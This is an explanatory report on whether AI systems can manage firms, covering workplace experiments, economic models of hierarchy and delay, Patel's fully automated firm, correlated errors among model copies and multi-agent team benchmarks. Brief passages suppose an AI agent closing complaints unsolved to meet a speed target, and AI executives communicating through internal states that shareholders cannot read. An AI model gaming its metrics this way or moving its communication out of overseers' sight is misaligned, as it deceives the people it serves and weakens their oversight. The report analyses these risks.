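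Interviews in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) suggest how trust breaks down. Workers said that the AI's decisions were presumed correct and that they had fewer chances to discuss them with anyone. "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers," one said. Losing this contact can affect output as well as morale. The team leaders in Peru knew their analysts' strengths because they dealt with them every day. If software replaces that daily contact, managers may gradually lose the knowledge that made their judgement useful.

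### Pay, turnover and injuries

Employers can also use an algorithm's reputation for fairness to pay people less. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, set up a workplace in the video game Minecraft. Each of the 382 workers had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly.

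Human managers paid workers an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed rules designed by people paid 18 cents, but workers were just as motivated and felt just as fairly treated. A second AI, trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents, and workers were less motivated and felt less fairly treated.

Dong and colleagues suggest that people take less offence at a poor rating from a machine because they do not see disrespect behind it. When human managers gave the ratings after getting advice from the first AI, workers again resented scores below their own estimate of their skill. The Minecraft players accepted less money because they thought the software was impartial. The Alibaba pickers thought so too, which may be why they worked faster.

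However, the players were mostly young men, and the experiment lasted about 40 minutes. They also could not talk to one another, whereas employees can compare payslips, organise or leave. Some of Uber's British drivers helped researchers document the fall in their pay after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. That study compared pay before and after the change, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, but it tracked real earnings for much longer.

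There is less evidence on turnover and injuries. The hiring experiment tracked whether people stayed, but only for a month, and it varied who interviewed them rather than who managed them. The Nordic survey measured workload and stress but not accidents. A worker who has to make up for every pause has a reason to hurry, so more injuries are plausible, but neither study can show whether they happen.

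### The parts of the job still untested

The experiments cover tasks whose results researchers can count fairly quickly, such as assigning cases, interviewing applicants, grading work and reminding people of deadlines. None put software in charge of setting a department's goals, dividing its budget, settling a quarrel or deciding whom to dismiss. They also provide little evidence on whether an algorithm can develop people over several years or keep a team together through a bad year.

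These tasks could account for much of what a good manager contributes. Chicago Booth's *What Leaders Can Do That Technology Can't* reports a 2023 estimate by Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson that replacing a poor manager with a good one helps a four-person team about as much as hiring a fifth person. How well software compares also depends on which manager it replaces. Peru's team leaders used their discretion to match cases to people, but a manager who gives the best shifts to his friends would be much easier to outperform.

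Some of these results will also become outdated sooner than others. The Peruvian program used a few numbers about each case, whereas a current language model could read an analyst's old reports and judge how well she writes. Workers' reactions may change more slowly, since a better model would not necessarily make an employee less likely to pad her captions or more likely to object when her pay falls.

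## Why do human managers limit how large and how fast a firm can be?

The case for AI managers rests largely on bandwidth, meaning how much information a manager can take in, process and pass on in a given time. A human manager can read only one report or attend one meeting at a time. Economists have modeled mathematically how these limits affect firms. The models, several of which date from the 1990s, were built with human staff in mind. They help explain why firms need layers of managers and why those layers make large firms slow.

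### Channels and layers

If everyone in a firm of *n* people has to keep up with everyone else, each person has *n*−1 others to keep up with. Counting each pair once gives *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs. Thirty people form 435 pairs and 150 people form 11,175, so a fivefold increase in staff produces about 26 times as many pairs.

If each pair of employees talks for five minutes a week, each person in the 30-person firm spends almost two and a half hours a week talking. In the 150-person firm, each person spends more than 12 hours. At 480 people, the conversations would fill a 40-hour week and leave no time for other work.

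A hierarchy avoids this. If everyone except the boss reports to one manager, 150 people need only 149 reporting lines, and each new employee adds one. But the firm has to pay managers, and people in different departments may have to communicate through a boss they share. Each manager who relays a message adds delay and may leave something out.

How much time and detail a firm loses this way depends on the span of control, the number of subordinates who report directly to one manager. Suppose each of a firm's 4,096 workers writes a report. Each manager combines the reports they receive into one and sends it up to the next layer. Reading a report takes an hour, and each relay keeps 80 per cent of the relevant detail. These figures are illustrative.

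| | Span of 8 | Span of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers in each layer, from the bottom | 512, 64, 8, 1 | 64, 1 |
| Managers in total | 585 | 65 |
| Relays between a worker and the top | 4 | 2 |
| Detail that reaches the top | 41% | 64% |
| Time until the top manager has read everything | 32 hours | 128 hours |

The flatter firm employs 520 fewer managers and loses less detail, but information takes four times as long to reach the top. Each of its managers has 64 reports to read, which takes more than a working week. With a span of 8, each manager finishes in a day, so information passes through all four layers in four days.

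A manager who could read 64 reports in the time others need for eight would avoid this trade-off. Two layers would then take 16 hours, which helps explain the appeal of using AI to remove layers, as the payments company Block has tried to do. But the example probably exaggerates the loss of detail. A good manager leaves out what her boss doesn't need, and a chief executive given 4,096 full reports would be no better informed.

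### Whether to know or to ask

Managers also answer questions. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) summarizes a model that Luis Garicano published in 2000. In the model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to a manager, who knows how to solve them all. This arrangement, called management by exception, means the firm doesn't have to teach every worker to solve every problem.

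Let *z* be the share of problems that a worker solves alone. Let *h* be the share of a manager's time that it would take to help one worker with every problem he meets. Each worker then takes up *h*(1−*z*) of the manager's time, and the number of workers she can manage is

span = 1 / (*h*(1−*z*))

Suppose a worker meets 20 problems a day and solves 80 per cent of them. He brings the other four to his manager, who spends 12 minutes on each. That takes 48 minutes, a tenth of her eight-hour day, so she can manage ten people. If better communication cuts each consultation to six minutes, *h* halves and she can manage 20. She can also manage 20 if consultations still take 12 minutes but training raises *z* from 0.8 to 0.9, because each worker then brings her two problems a day instead of four.

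The two improvements have opposite effects on who makes decisions, because the firm chooses how much to train its workers. It keeps the cost per worker as low as possible, and the part of that cost it can influence is

*c*(*z*) + *h*(1−*z*)*w*

where *c*(*z*) is the cost of teaching a worker to solve a share *z* of his problems, and *w* is what the manager costs. The firm stops training workers when a little more training would cost as much as the manager's time it saves. If learning becomes cheaper, workers learn more and decide more for themselves. If asking becomes cheaper, the firm trains them less and they ask more often, so more of the decisions move up to the manager.

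Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with nurses and ambassadors. Better access to medical information lets a nurse diagnose complaints that once required a doctor. A century ago, an ambassador could decide on matters of war and peace because he could not easily consult his government. Ambassadors today can ask for instructions and make few major decisions.

Faster communication therefore may not widen the span at all. In the example, once consultations take six minutes, the firm may train workers less, so that *z* falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Each worker then brings eight problems a day, which take 48 minutes, and the manager can again handle only ten workers. If each extra week of training removes the same fraction of a worker's remaining questions, the increase in questions exactly offsets the time saved on each one. In other cases the span can rise or fall. Staff whose manager answers instantly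 may stop working things out for themselves.

Later versions of the model let people differ in ability. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006), hierarchies increase pay differences, and less skilled people learn and earn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone. *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (2016) applies the model to American lawyers and estimates that working in hierarchies makes them at least 30 per cent more productive, because experts can spend their time on the problems that need them. The gain is inferred from lawyers' earnings and how they organise their work, so the estimate depends on the model being roughly right.

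### A limit on speed

A firm can process reports faster by hiring more people, but only up to a point. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models managers as information processors of limited capacity and examines how the number of processors affects the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

Adding up sales shows why a limit exists. Suppose a company needs to total the sales figures from its 4,096 shops, and a clerk can add two figures in a minute. One clerk would need 4,095 minutes, or about 68 hours. With 2,048 clerks, each adds one pair in the first minute, which leaves 2,048 subtotals. In the second minute, half of the clerks add those subtotals in pairs, and so on until there is a single total after 12 minutes. Hiring more clerks would not make this faster, because every pair already has a clerk.

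*Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) explains that combining *n* figures in pairs takes at least log₂ *n* rounds. A company with twice as many shops therefore needs only one more round, but the number of rounds keeps rising as the company grows. Radner's model also counts the time it takes to send messages between processors, so dividing up the work reduces the delay but increases total labour.

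Radner later called this the "iron law of delay". It applies to machines as well as people. Faster processors shorten each round, but the number of rounds still grows with the amount of data. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, described it as a folk theorem rather than a general mathematical result. The exact calculation holds for tasks such as adding numbers or finding the largest, where it doesn't matter which figures are combined first. He also observed that memos and emails had become much cheaper to send than to process, so faster networks alone would not remove the delay.

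Delay matters because information goes out of date. If a company takes a year to analyse its sales, its production plan will be obsolete before anyone finishes it. Van Zandt modelled a head office that divides a resource, such as capital, among *n* shops whose needs keep changing. A head office that does all the work itself needs 4 + log₂ *n* periods to calculate each allocation, or 16 periods for 4,096 shops. Every allocation therefore uses figures that are 16 periods old.

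The company can instead set up 64 divisions of 64 shops each. A division office needs only ten periods to share out its resources, so each shop's allocation within its division reflects more recent conditions. But head office has to wait for the divisions' figures, so it uses information that is 20 periods old to decide how much each division gets. Van Zandt's formulas imply about 2 per cent more calculation in total. The extra layer is usually worth the extra calculation, and it also raises the most efficient size of the firm.

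Even with divisions, firms in this model can become too large. Once managers have to be paid, the cost per shop rises when a firm grows beyond a certain size. That size is smaller when conditions change faster, because old information loses its value sooner. A large firm is therefore at less of a disadvantage in a stable business, such as running a reservoir, than in one where customers want something different every month.

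### Why a big firm cannot simply copy small ones

A large firm cannot always react as quickly as small firms by running its divisions the way small firms run themselves. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) explains why, using the example of a company that sets its total output to meet demand from many sales offices. Each division can forecast its own demand as quickly as a small firm can. But someone then has to combine the forecasts, and by the time they finish, the information is older than what a small firm would use. The company could skip this step by letting each division decide its own output, but it would then be a group of separate firms with a common owner.

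Size has advantages too. When sales at different offices rise and fall independently, the changes partly cancel out, so total demand is easier to predict than demand at any one office. News about one market can also improve forecasts for others, and a large firm has to analyse it only once. Van Zandt and Radner found that under some assumptions these advantages outweigh the delay at every size, because a large firm can combine recent information on some offices with older information on the rest. Under other assumptions, the delay eventually makes larger firms less efficient.

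This describes more precisely the diminishing returns to management that Coase described. It also suggests that greater bandwidth would help large firms most in businesses where delay holds them back. If small firms have an advantage because their owners work harder, for instance, faster reports would not remove it.

### Specialists and overloaded bosses

None of this explains why people would divide up information when passing it on takes so much effort. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) attributes it to specialisation. People take time to absorb new information, and they become faster if they always deal with the same kind.

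Suppose a clerk who handles both customs forms and invoices needs ten minutes per document. If two clerks each specialise in one type, they need only six minutes per document, but someone then has to spend three more combining their results. The total is nine minutes, so specialising saves time. If combining the results took five minutes, the total would be eleven, and each clerk should handle both types alone.

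Bolton and Dewatripont found that the most efficient networks are centralised, with people delegating to subordinates only when overloaded. In this model, a boss with more capacity would need fewer people below her to process information. An earlier version, *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), stresses that a firm also saves time by restricting who talks to whom. For example, requiring designers to go through their head of department before contacting the factory can spare the factory dozens of interruptions.

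In a short survey, Dewatripont and Bolton (1995) distinguish two kinds of speed that a firm may care about: delay, which is how long it takes to deal with one piece of information, and throughput, which is how much information it can deal with in a given time. The 4,096-worker firm with a span of 8 has good throughput. It can produce a new company-wide report every day, because each layer starts on the next batch as soon as it has passed on the last. But each report still takes four days to get through the layers. That delay may be fine for planning next year's budget, but not for responding to a competitor's price cut that morning.

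### What earlier technology did to hierarchies

Computers have made it easier to find information and to communicate, so economists can test some of these predictions. Most studies counted all computing equipment together, which would hide any opposite effects of different technologies. Bloom and colleagues separated technologies that help people find information from those that help them communicate. They combined a 2006 survey of plant managers with records of software use at about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers told interviewers how many people reported to them, how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring and new products.

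| Technology | What it makes cheaper | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning (ERP), which brings a firm's data into one system | Information for plant managers | Plant managers decide more | As predicted |
| Computer-assisted design and manufacturing | Information for production workers | Workers decide more, and plant managers have wider spans | As predicted |
| Intranets, which connect a firm's sites | Communication | Plant managers and workers decide less; spans could widen or narrow | Plant managers decide less; no clear effect on workers or spans |

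The results for plant managers are the most informative because the two technologies had opposite effects. Both should have given plant managers more freedom if they had mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, and less if they had mainly helped headquarters know what was going on.

This correlation could also arise if firms that already delegate more buy different software. To check, Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest seller of ERP systems, has its headquarters. Firms nearer to Walldorf were more likely to adopt ERP, and continental European firms closer to the town also gave their plant managers more autonomy. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of the data lines that connect company sites. Both checks supported the original results, but Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that distance and prices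 predicted adoption less strongly than they would have liked.

The effects were modest. Bloom and colleagues calculated the effect of a 60 per cent rise in the use of each technology, roughly the gap in computing equipment between Europe and the United States in the early 2000s. Plant managers' autonomy would rise by 0.038 standard deviations with more ERP and fall by 0.040 with more intranets. They consider these effects substantial, since the share of graduates would have to rise by 38 per cent to change autonomy by as much. But the same increase in design and manufacturing software would widen plant managers' spans by only 0.4 per cent, partly because relatively few plants used it to begin with. These technologies changed who made decisions, but their effect on spans was far too small to turn a span of 8 into one of 64.

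There is less evidence on firm size, and it does not clearly favour large firms. Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms. If delay limits firm size, the opposite would be expected, because faster processing should let firms grow. Van Zandt and Radner suggest that the same technology may also make a firm's competitors and markets change faster, so that it has to react sooner. Technology may also make it cheaper to buy from other firms as well as to manage people, a possibility Coase raised about the telephone. Either effect could also offset some of the benefit that large firms would get from AI managers.

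### Motivation, trust and conflict

These models assume that a firm's staff want the same thing but have too little time. Van Zandt and Radner explicitly leave aside incentives and governance, and Dewatripont and Bolton's survey assumes no incentive problems. In Garicano's model, workers solve every problem they can and ask for help with the rest. Real workers may hide mistakes for fear of looking incompetent, or pass on tedious problems they could have solved. Their manager then has to spend time finding out what happened, so she can manage fewer people than the formula suggests.

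Bloom and colleagues checked whether pay could explain their results by controlling for how much of each plant manager's salary came from bonuses and how much more he would earn if promoted. This barely changed the estimated effects of the technologies, though the researchers call the test crude because it leaves out other incentives, such as those of production workers.

Trust affects how firms delegate even when information is easy to get. Three of the same four economists found in earlier work that plant managers tend to have more autonomy in places where people trust one another more. In the example of the 4,096 workers, each relay loses a fifth of the detail by accident, but a division head who wants a larger budget may leave out the worst figures on purpose. Reading faster won't help a boss find figures that were left out of the report, although it may give her more time to check the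 original records.

The models also assume that someone has already worked out the best way to organise the firm. Radner noted in 1996 that even simple versions of this design problem quickly became too hard to solve. So a company that reorganises its departments can easily make things worse, no matter how quickly its managers read.

Conflict is the hardest part of management to fit into models based on adding up figures. A manager can combine two sales forecasts in a minute, but when two division heads each want the other's factory to close, someone needs the authority to decide. In *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999), the owners have that authority but too little time to use it, so they delegate decisions to subordinates, who are also short of time and delegate further. With more time, the owners could settle more of these disputes themselves, but they would still need the losing division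 to carry out the decision, and its managers may delay or leave.

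## Which of those limits would AI managers escape?

In the models in the previous section, the limits on firms come largely from how slowly people read, learn and pass on what they know. An AI model reads far faster than a person, and a firm can run as many copies of it as it can pay for. The strongest case that this will transform management is *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel thinks people focus too much on how clever a single AI will be and too little on what many AIs can do together because they are software.

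The essay describes firms with no human workers and assumes that AI can do basically anything a person can. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that it roughly described how such firms would work. But several of the mechanisms he describes would also help an AI manager with human staff, and researchers have tested some of them on existing models.

### Five advantages of being software

The simplest advantage is copying. A company that wants another first-rate engineer has to find one, hire her and wait while she learns the business. With AI workers, it could copy the best one it has, including its tacit knowledge. It would also pay for training only once. If teaching an AI everything about a company's products costs $10 million, the cost per copy is $1 million with ten copies but only $1,000 with 10,000.

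Patel expects copying AIs to change management even more than other work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee some 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and answer every customer. In Garicano's model of hierarchies, cheaper training lets workers decide more for themselves. Patel's copies would also decide more for themselves, but with the chief executive's judgement, so the firm could delegate without losing control.

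The next mechanism is merging. A central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would absorb what the copies learn on the job. The copies could send it written summaries or share their internal representations, or engineers could edit its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

An AI chief executive could also think about the firm's most important decisions for as long as the firm pays for computing, whereas a human one has a fixed number of hours. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on this. Before buying eBay, for instance, its AI chief executive could simulate the regulators' response and three years of competition with Amazon, and then compare 1,000 strategies.

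For routine work, the firm would distil specialists by training smaller, cheaper models to reproduce some of a large model's abilities. One specialist might know every component in a data centre. Whole firms could also evolve, because an owner could copy a successful company, vary the copies and keep those that earned the most, which is hard to do with a company made of people.

### The cost of reading everything

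Suppose a company's 5,000 employees each write 2,000 words a day in emails, reports and messages, for a total of 10 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 83 full-time readers to read it all. At $30 an hour, they would cost about $20,000 a day.

AI managers have already escaped the limit on reading time. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the day's 10 million words come to about 13 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens for text the model reads, or about $107 for the day. Text the model writes costs $40 per million tokens, so even if it wrote a word of analysis for every word it read, the total would be about $640.

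But an AI manager that reads everything may still miss connections, because a model can only take a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, or about 690,000 words, so one day of the company's messages would fill 15 windows. Suppose a customer complains about a cracked lid on the same day that a buyer mentions a new supplier of plastic. If the company divides its messages at random, those two will land in the same window only about one time in 15. Sorting messages by topic would help, but only if whoever sorts them suspects that the cracked lid and the new supplier are connected.

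Remembering is harder still, because after 250 working days the company has about 3.3 billion tokens of text, and rereading them all to answer one question would cost about $27,000. Companies therefore use retrieval, in which a search program finds passages that look relevant and gives the model only those. This tends to work when the question contains a good clue, such as an order number, but less well when nobody knows what to look for.

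Someone also has to combine the findings from the 15 windows, which brings back a small hierarchy. It would still be much flatter than one with four layers of managers, and each step could take minutes instead of a day. Radner's law of delay still applies, but for many decisions the delay would be too short to matter.

An AI manager also lacks any information that people never write down. *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* (2024) recommends that firms record far more of how they work. People find it easier to ask a colleague, but an AI agent loses the benefit of its speed when it has to wait for a person's answer. New firms may have an advantage, since keeping good records from the start is easier than reconstructing twenty years of habits.

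### From the manager's head to head office

If AI turns what local managers know into records, head office may no longer need to let them make decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) develop this argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* as a reply to a famous case against central planning.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody could plan an economy from the centre because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which steamers are sailing half empty. Statistics leave this out because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. The "man on the spot" therefore has to make the decisions, and he learns what he needs to know about everywhere else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without having to know whether a mine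 has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply this reasoning to a firm, such as a chain of cafés, in their model. A manager who owns her café has good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from knowing it if she fell out with head office. As long as only she has that knowledge, the business does better if she owns the ovens too. But if AI can extract the knowledge from sales records, head office can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and run all the cafés together.

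Head office also needs the capacity to use what it knows. Central ownership is sure to produce more in their model if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N*+1)/(*N*−1))

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number head office can keep track of. The multiplier λ is how much more a manager's effort is worth when head office directs the cafés together, and α is the share of her effort's value that she could get without head office.

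Suppose there are 100 cafés, α is 0.2 and λ is 1.5. If head office can keep track of only 50 cafés, the right-hand side is 2.4 and the condition fails. If it can keep track of all 100, the right-hand side falls to 1.2 and the condition holds. The condition starts to hold when head office can keep track of 81 cafés. Below that number, the formula does not determine which arrangement is better.

Much weaker software has already centralised some firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how, in the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. But in the study by Bloom and colleagues, systems that brought a firm's data together gave plant managers more freedom.

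Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that head-office staff have tacit knowledge too. A franchise manual already spells out much of a local manager's job, whereas head-office staff know about marketing and supply chains. AI could give an independent restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that only a chain could once afford. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect control to centralise where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. That seems more likely for an airline, where a late plane in one city strands passengers in another, than for restaurants.

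### What survives of Hayek's argument

Hayek's point about statistics is much weaker now, because an AI manager can read the captain's own message about his half-empty ship and does not have to rely on summary statistics.

His point about knowledge people cannot put into words is stronger. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and speech that something is wrong. The bank's records might include a transcript and the borrower's accounts but not the handshake, because somebody chose what to record. Defenders of AI reply that a model only has to predict repayment as well as she does, and that it might learn to do so from video and past loans. People once thought that driving depended on skills nobody could write down, and cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute answers that human intentions are much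 harder to interpret than roads. A bank could test whether the model predicts as well as the manager by comparing default rates on the loans each approves.

Some knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but the company launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. The need for such experiments is a good argument against replacing markets with a computer, but a weaker one against AI-run firms, since an AI manager could also launch a product and see whether it sells.

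Firms also rely on outside prices. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that companies can plan internally only because external markets supply prices, and that AI does not change this. Patel largely agrees. He expects AI-run firms to grow very large but still to need profits and losses to show them when their plans have gone wrong. Relying on outside prices is a problem for a firm that has absorbed the whole economy, but not for an AI-run firm with competitors and suppliers.

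### How much copies can share

Patel expects AI workers to communicate by exchanging internal states, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Today's agents typically send each other text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods for sharing internal states directly. A token carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a model's internal state at a single step has room for more than 40,000. The state can include the alternatives the model considered and how confident it was. But comparing one state with one token overstates the advantage of the new methods, because a 3,000-token memo has about as much room as one state, and nobody knows how much of the state is useful.

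Copies of one model can exchange internal states most easily, because their states have the same format. *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting such exchanges from tampering, reports that they have improved accuracy in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. But the methods require access to the internal states of both models, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have. People also can't read the messages, so Liu expects agents to keep using text where humans need to check the work. Patel himself says that using words or other discrete symbols may help by forcing the sender to compress what it knows into something useful.

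Without such methods, copies stop being identical as soon as they start work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes each agent in a team as working from its own local context, with no automatic view of the whole. A copy that has spent the morning negotiating with a supplier has information that the others won't have until it sends it to them.

Passing information between AI models takes bandwidth. If each of Patel's 30,000 AI middle managers wrote a 500-word summary every day, the central model would have 15 million words to read. That is 50% more than the 5,000 employees wrote, and enough to fill 22 context windows. The summaries would also leave things out, as human managers' reports do.

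### Copies with the same blind spots

One way to put more thought into a decision is to ask many copies of a model the same question and take a vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes this method for making AI systems reliable, and assumes that separate runs of a model make independent errors. If three copies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time.

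The assumption often fails. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model typically reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent. If the copies' errors had been independent and cancelled out on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74 per cent.

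They express the problem as an effective number of independent opinions:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N*−1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of copies and ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from mistakes common to every copy. In a typical model ρ was 0.906, so 30 copies were worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1 independent opinions. When the copies debated for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93 per cent but the shared error stayed the same. They had become more unanimous without becoming more accurate.

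Fortuna and Bertalanič used small models with extended reasoning switched off. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but copies of the same model still tend to be wrong about the same cases. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested how well models infer what a teammate is doing or wants, which is a large part of a manager's job. GPT-5.4-mini misread 32 per cent of teammates and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11 per cent. But the chance that three copies all misread the same teammate was 16 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and still 9 per cent for Opus. If the errors had been independent, the figure for Opus would have been 0.15 per cent. These figures imply that when one copy of Opus was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five.

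Shared errors can help or harm a firm, depending on how the copies work together. Suppose two copies are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If a mistake by either spoils an order, independent errors spoil 36 per cent of orders, while fully shared errors spoil only 20 per cent. But if the second copy checks the first, so that an order is spoiled only when both are wrong, independent errors spoil 4 per cent of orders and fully shared errors spoil 20 per cent. A firm run by copies might therefore keep its departments consistent but be bad at auditing itself.

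Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was higher among more accurate models. Part of this agreement may arise because some questions mislead everyone. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much excess agreement there appears to be depends on how one expects independent models to behave. Human managers who went to the same business schools presumably share blind spots too.

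More thought can also mean reasoning for longer, collecting new data or running a trial, none of which these experiments test. Extra thought is most likely to help when the firm can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests. A firm can't check its strategy for buying eBay until after the purchase. If its AI misunderstands the regulators, all 1,000 simulations may contain the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These models are no longer the best available, but the result suggests that consulting another developer's model would have given little protection against such mistakes.

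Shared blind spots are also a problem for Patel's idea of evolving whole firms, because selection needs variety. The owner would have to make the copies differ, and then tell good management from luck. Suppose 1,000 identical firms each have a 50% chance of a good year each year. About 31 of them will have five good years in a row, and copying those 31 would not improve management. Even a well-managed firm could copy only its software, not its premises or its customers' trust.

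### Staff with something to hide

Being able to read more helps a manager only if what people write is accurate. Hayek noted that others can use a person's special knowledge only if they leave the decision to him or have his "active coöperation". Employees who know that an AI reads every message may have frank conversations in person instead. Some will write whatever the AI seems to reward, as the online workers did when they padded their captions for ChatGPT.

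People may also stop learning things worth passing on. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the café manager studies her neighbourhood partly because the knowledge strengthens her position. Once head office can take that knowledge from her, she has less reason to make the effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills.

An AI manager can check for dishonesty more thoroughly than a busy human manager, since it can compare every report with the till, the delivery records and the complaints. A fully automated firm would have no employees to mislead it, but suppliers could still mislead it about their costs, which they know better than it does, and customers could still mislead it to get refunds.

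### One model, several bosses

Patel argues that a firm run by copies would have no principal-agent problem, because every copy would pursue only the firm's profit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that an AI agent has no interests of its own, such as a taste for leisure or perks, which removes one classic source of the problem. But the owner still can't write down everything he wants, so an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them without solving anything.

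Copies can also have different goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told that the flight should go to Copenhagen. The copies might cooperate or compete. Similarly, if a company told one copy to cut purchasing costs and another to reduce returns, they could disagree about the cheap plastic lids much as two human department heads would. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) adds that a supervising agent cannot see everything its subordinates know or do, partly because its context window is too small.

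The company could give every copy the same goal, the profit of the whole firm, which would remove the conflict over whose target matters more. But the purchasing copy would then have to work out how a cheaper lid affects returns, and the other copy has the information it needs. The firm would resemble those in Radner's and Van Zandt's models, where everyone shares the same goal and delay still makes some firms too large.

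Patel also expects the principal-agent problem to get worse at the top of the firm. The AIs running the firm would know everything about it, while its shareholders would know as little as they do now. If the AIs communicated through internal states instead of text, the shareholders could not read their discussions.

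## Do teams of AI agents coordinate better than teams of people?

Patel's fully automated firm would be an enormous team of AI agents. Much smaller teams already write software and answer research questions, and researchers have tested how well they work together. Most of these tests compare a team of agents with a single agent, and very few compare it with a team of people. There is therefore much better evidence on when AI agents coordinate well than on whether they coordinate better than people.

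### Three ways to organise a team

Suppose a company asks a team of agents whether it should buy a competitor. In one common design, a lead agent gives the accounts to one helper, the lawsuits to another and the customer reviews to a third, then writes a recommendation from what they send back. A team of peers has no leader, and its agents message one another until they agree or vote. Independent agents each write a report without communicating, and a program pools the results.

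The research tool in Anthropic's Claude chatbot uses a lead agent with helpers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that this team beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's own test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent failed with a slow, step-by-step search.

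Early versions of the lead agent delegated poorly and sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. After a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers fixed much of this by having the lead agent give each helper a clear objective and boundaries.

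Much of the team's advantage probably came from extra computation. Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. But a single agent can't always make good use of more tokens, because its context window fills up. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent, which a firm may value even if the answers are no better.

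### One agent or several on the same budget

To separate the effect of coordination from that of extra computing, researchers have to give a single agent as much computing as the team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the instructions and tools the same. The table shows how much each team design raised or lowered the success rate, relative to a single agent, on five of the paper's six tests.

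| Task | One agent's success rate | Lead agent with helpers | Peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

On the remaining test, which involved typing commands to run a computer system, a lead agent with helpers did 19 per cent worse than a single agent. Across all tasks and team designs, using a team lowered performance by 0.3 per cent on average.

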